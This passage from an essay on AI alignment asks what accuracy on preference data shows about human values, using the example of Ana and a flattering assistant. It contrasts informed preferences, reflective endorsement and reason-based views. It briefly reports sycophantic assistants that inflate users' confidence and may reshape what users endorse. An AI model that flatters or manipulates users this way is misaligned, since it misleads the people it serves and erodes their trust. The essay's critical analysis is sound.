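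People can still use an accurate model to find habits to reflect on. Ana might never have noticed hers without the model. But evidence that people endorse a habit has to come from a different question. The builder could ask people to choose between policies for an assistant, such as "point out errors even when I sound sure" and "support my decisions unless I ask for criticism". A model that predicted those choices would at least be about what people endorse.

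The answers would need as much checking as any other measurement. Few people will say they want flattery, but many would say they want encouragement, and a builder could use either word for the same feature. People may also disown a preference because it sounds embarrassing. The assistant may also shape what they endorse. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so satisfying those preferences doesn't show whether a system respects people or has changed what they want. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became surer of themselves after a single exposure to sycophantic advice. If Ana had used such an assistant for a year, she might have endorsed it, but her endorsement would count for less. Asking people who have used both kinds of assistant would help somewhat.

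### Values as reasons

The philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit held that what we ought to do depends on reasons, and that these reasons usually come from facts about the situation rather than from our desires. If Ana's plan leaves out the rent, that is a reason to tell her, whether or not she would like or endorse being told. Preferences can still matter on this view, since the fact that someone enjoys jazz is a reason to recommend a jazz club. But people can miss a reason or respond to something that isn't one.

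Accuracy on preference data is then evidence about values only to the extent that people are good at noticing reasons. They are probably good at noticing whether an explanation is clear, because a clear explanation is one that readers can follow. They are likely to be worse at judging the dose of a drug. A builder can partly check how good people are by giving them questions with known answers and measuring how often they choose the correct reply. On this view, people can also make the same choice for good or bad reasons, and data on choices alone doesn't show which reasons they had. In the kidney interviews, for example, the risk to the new organ may have been a good reason to count heavy drinking against a patient, while blaming the patient for drinking may have been a bad one.

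Ana's protest counts for something because she may have seen a real reason against flattery, but it isn't decisive. If she had just lost her shop in a fire, a reply that took her side might be kinder and better than the blunt one she says she wants. Critics can object that somebody has to decide what the reasons are, and that a company could use this view to overrule its users whenever it liked. Defenders can answer that reasons, unlike weights, are things the company can state and other people can dispute. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open what to do when people have heard all the arguments and still disagree.

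The table shows what each view implies about Ana's preference for agreement, depending on what further questions reveal.

| What further questions reveal | Informed preferences | Reflective endorsement | Values as reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers agreement only when she can't check the facts, and disowns it | Shouldn't count | Shouldn't count | Shouldn't count where it misleads her |
| She prefers it even when she knows the facts, but disowns it | Counts, unless she has a stronger preference for correction | Shouldn't count | Depends on whether it does her any good |
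| She prefers it when she knows the facts, and endorses it | Counts | Counts | Depends on whether it does her any good |

The original accuracy figure would be the same in all three rows. The views largely agree in the first row, so a company could stop rewarding agreement with factual mistakes without deciding which view is right. It would have to choose a view to make changes in the other two rows.
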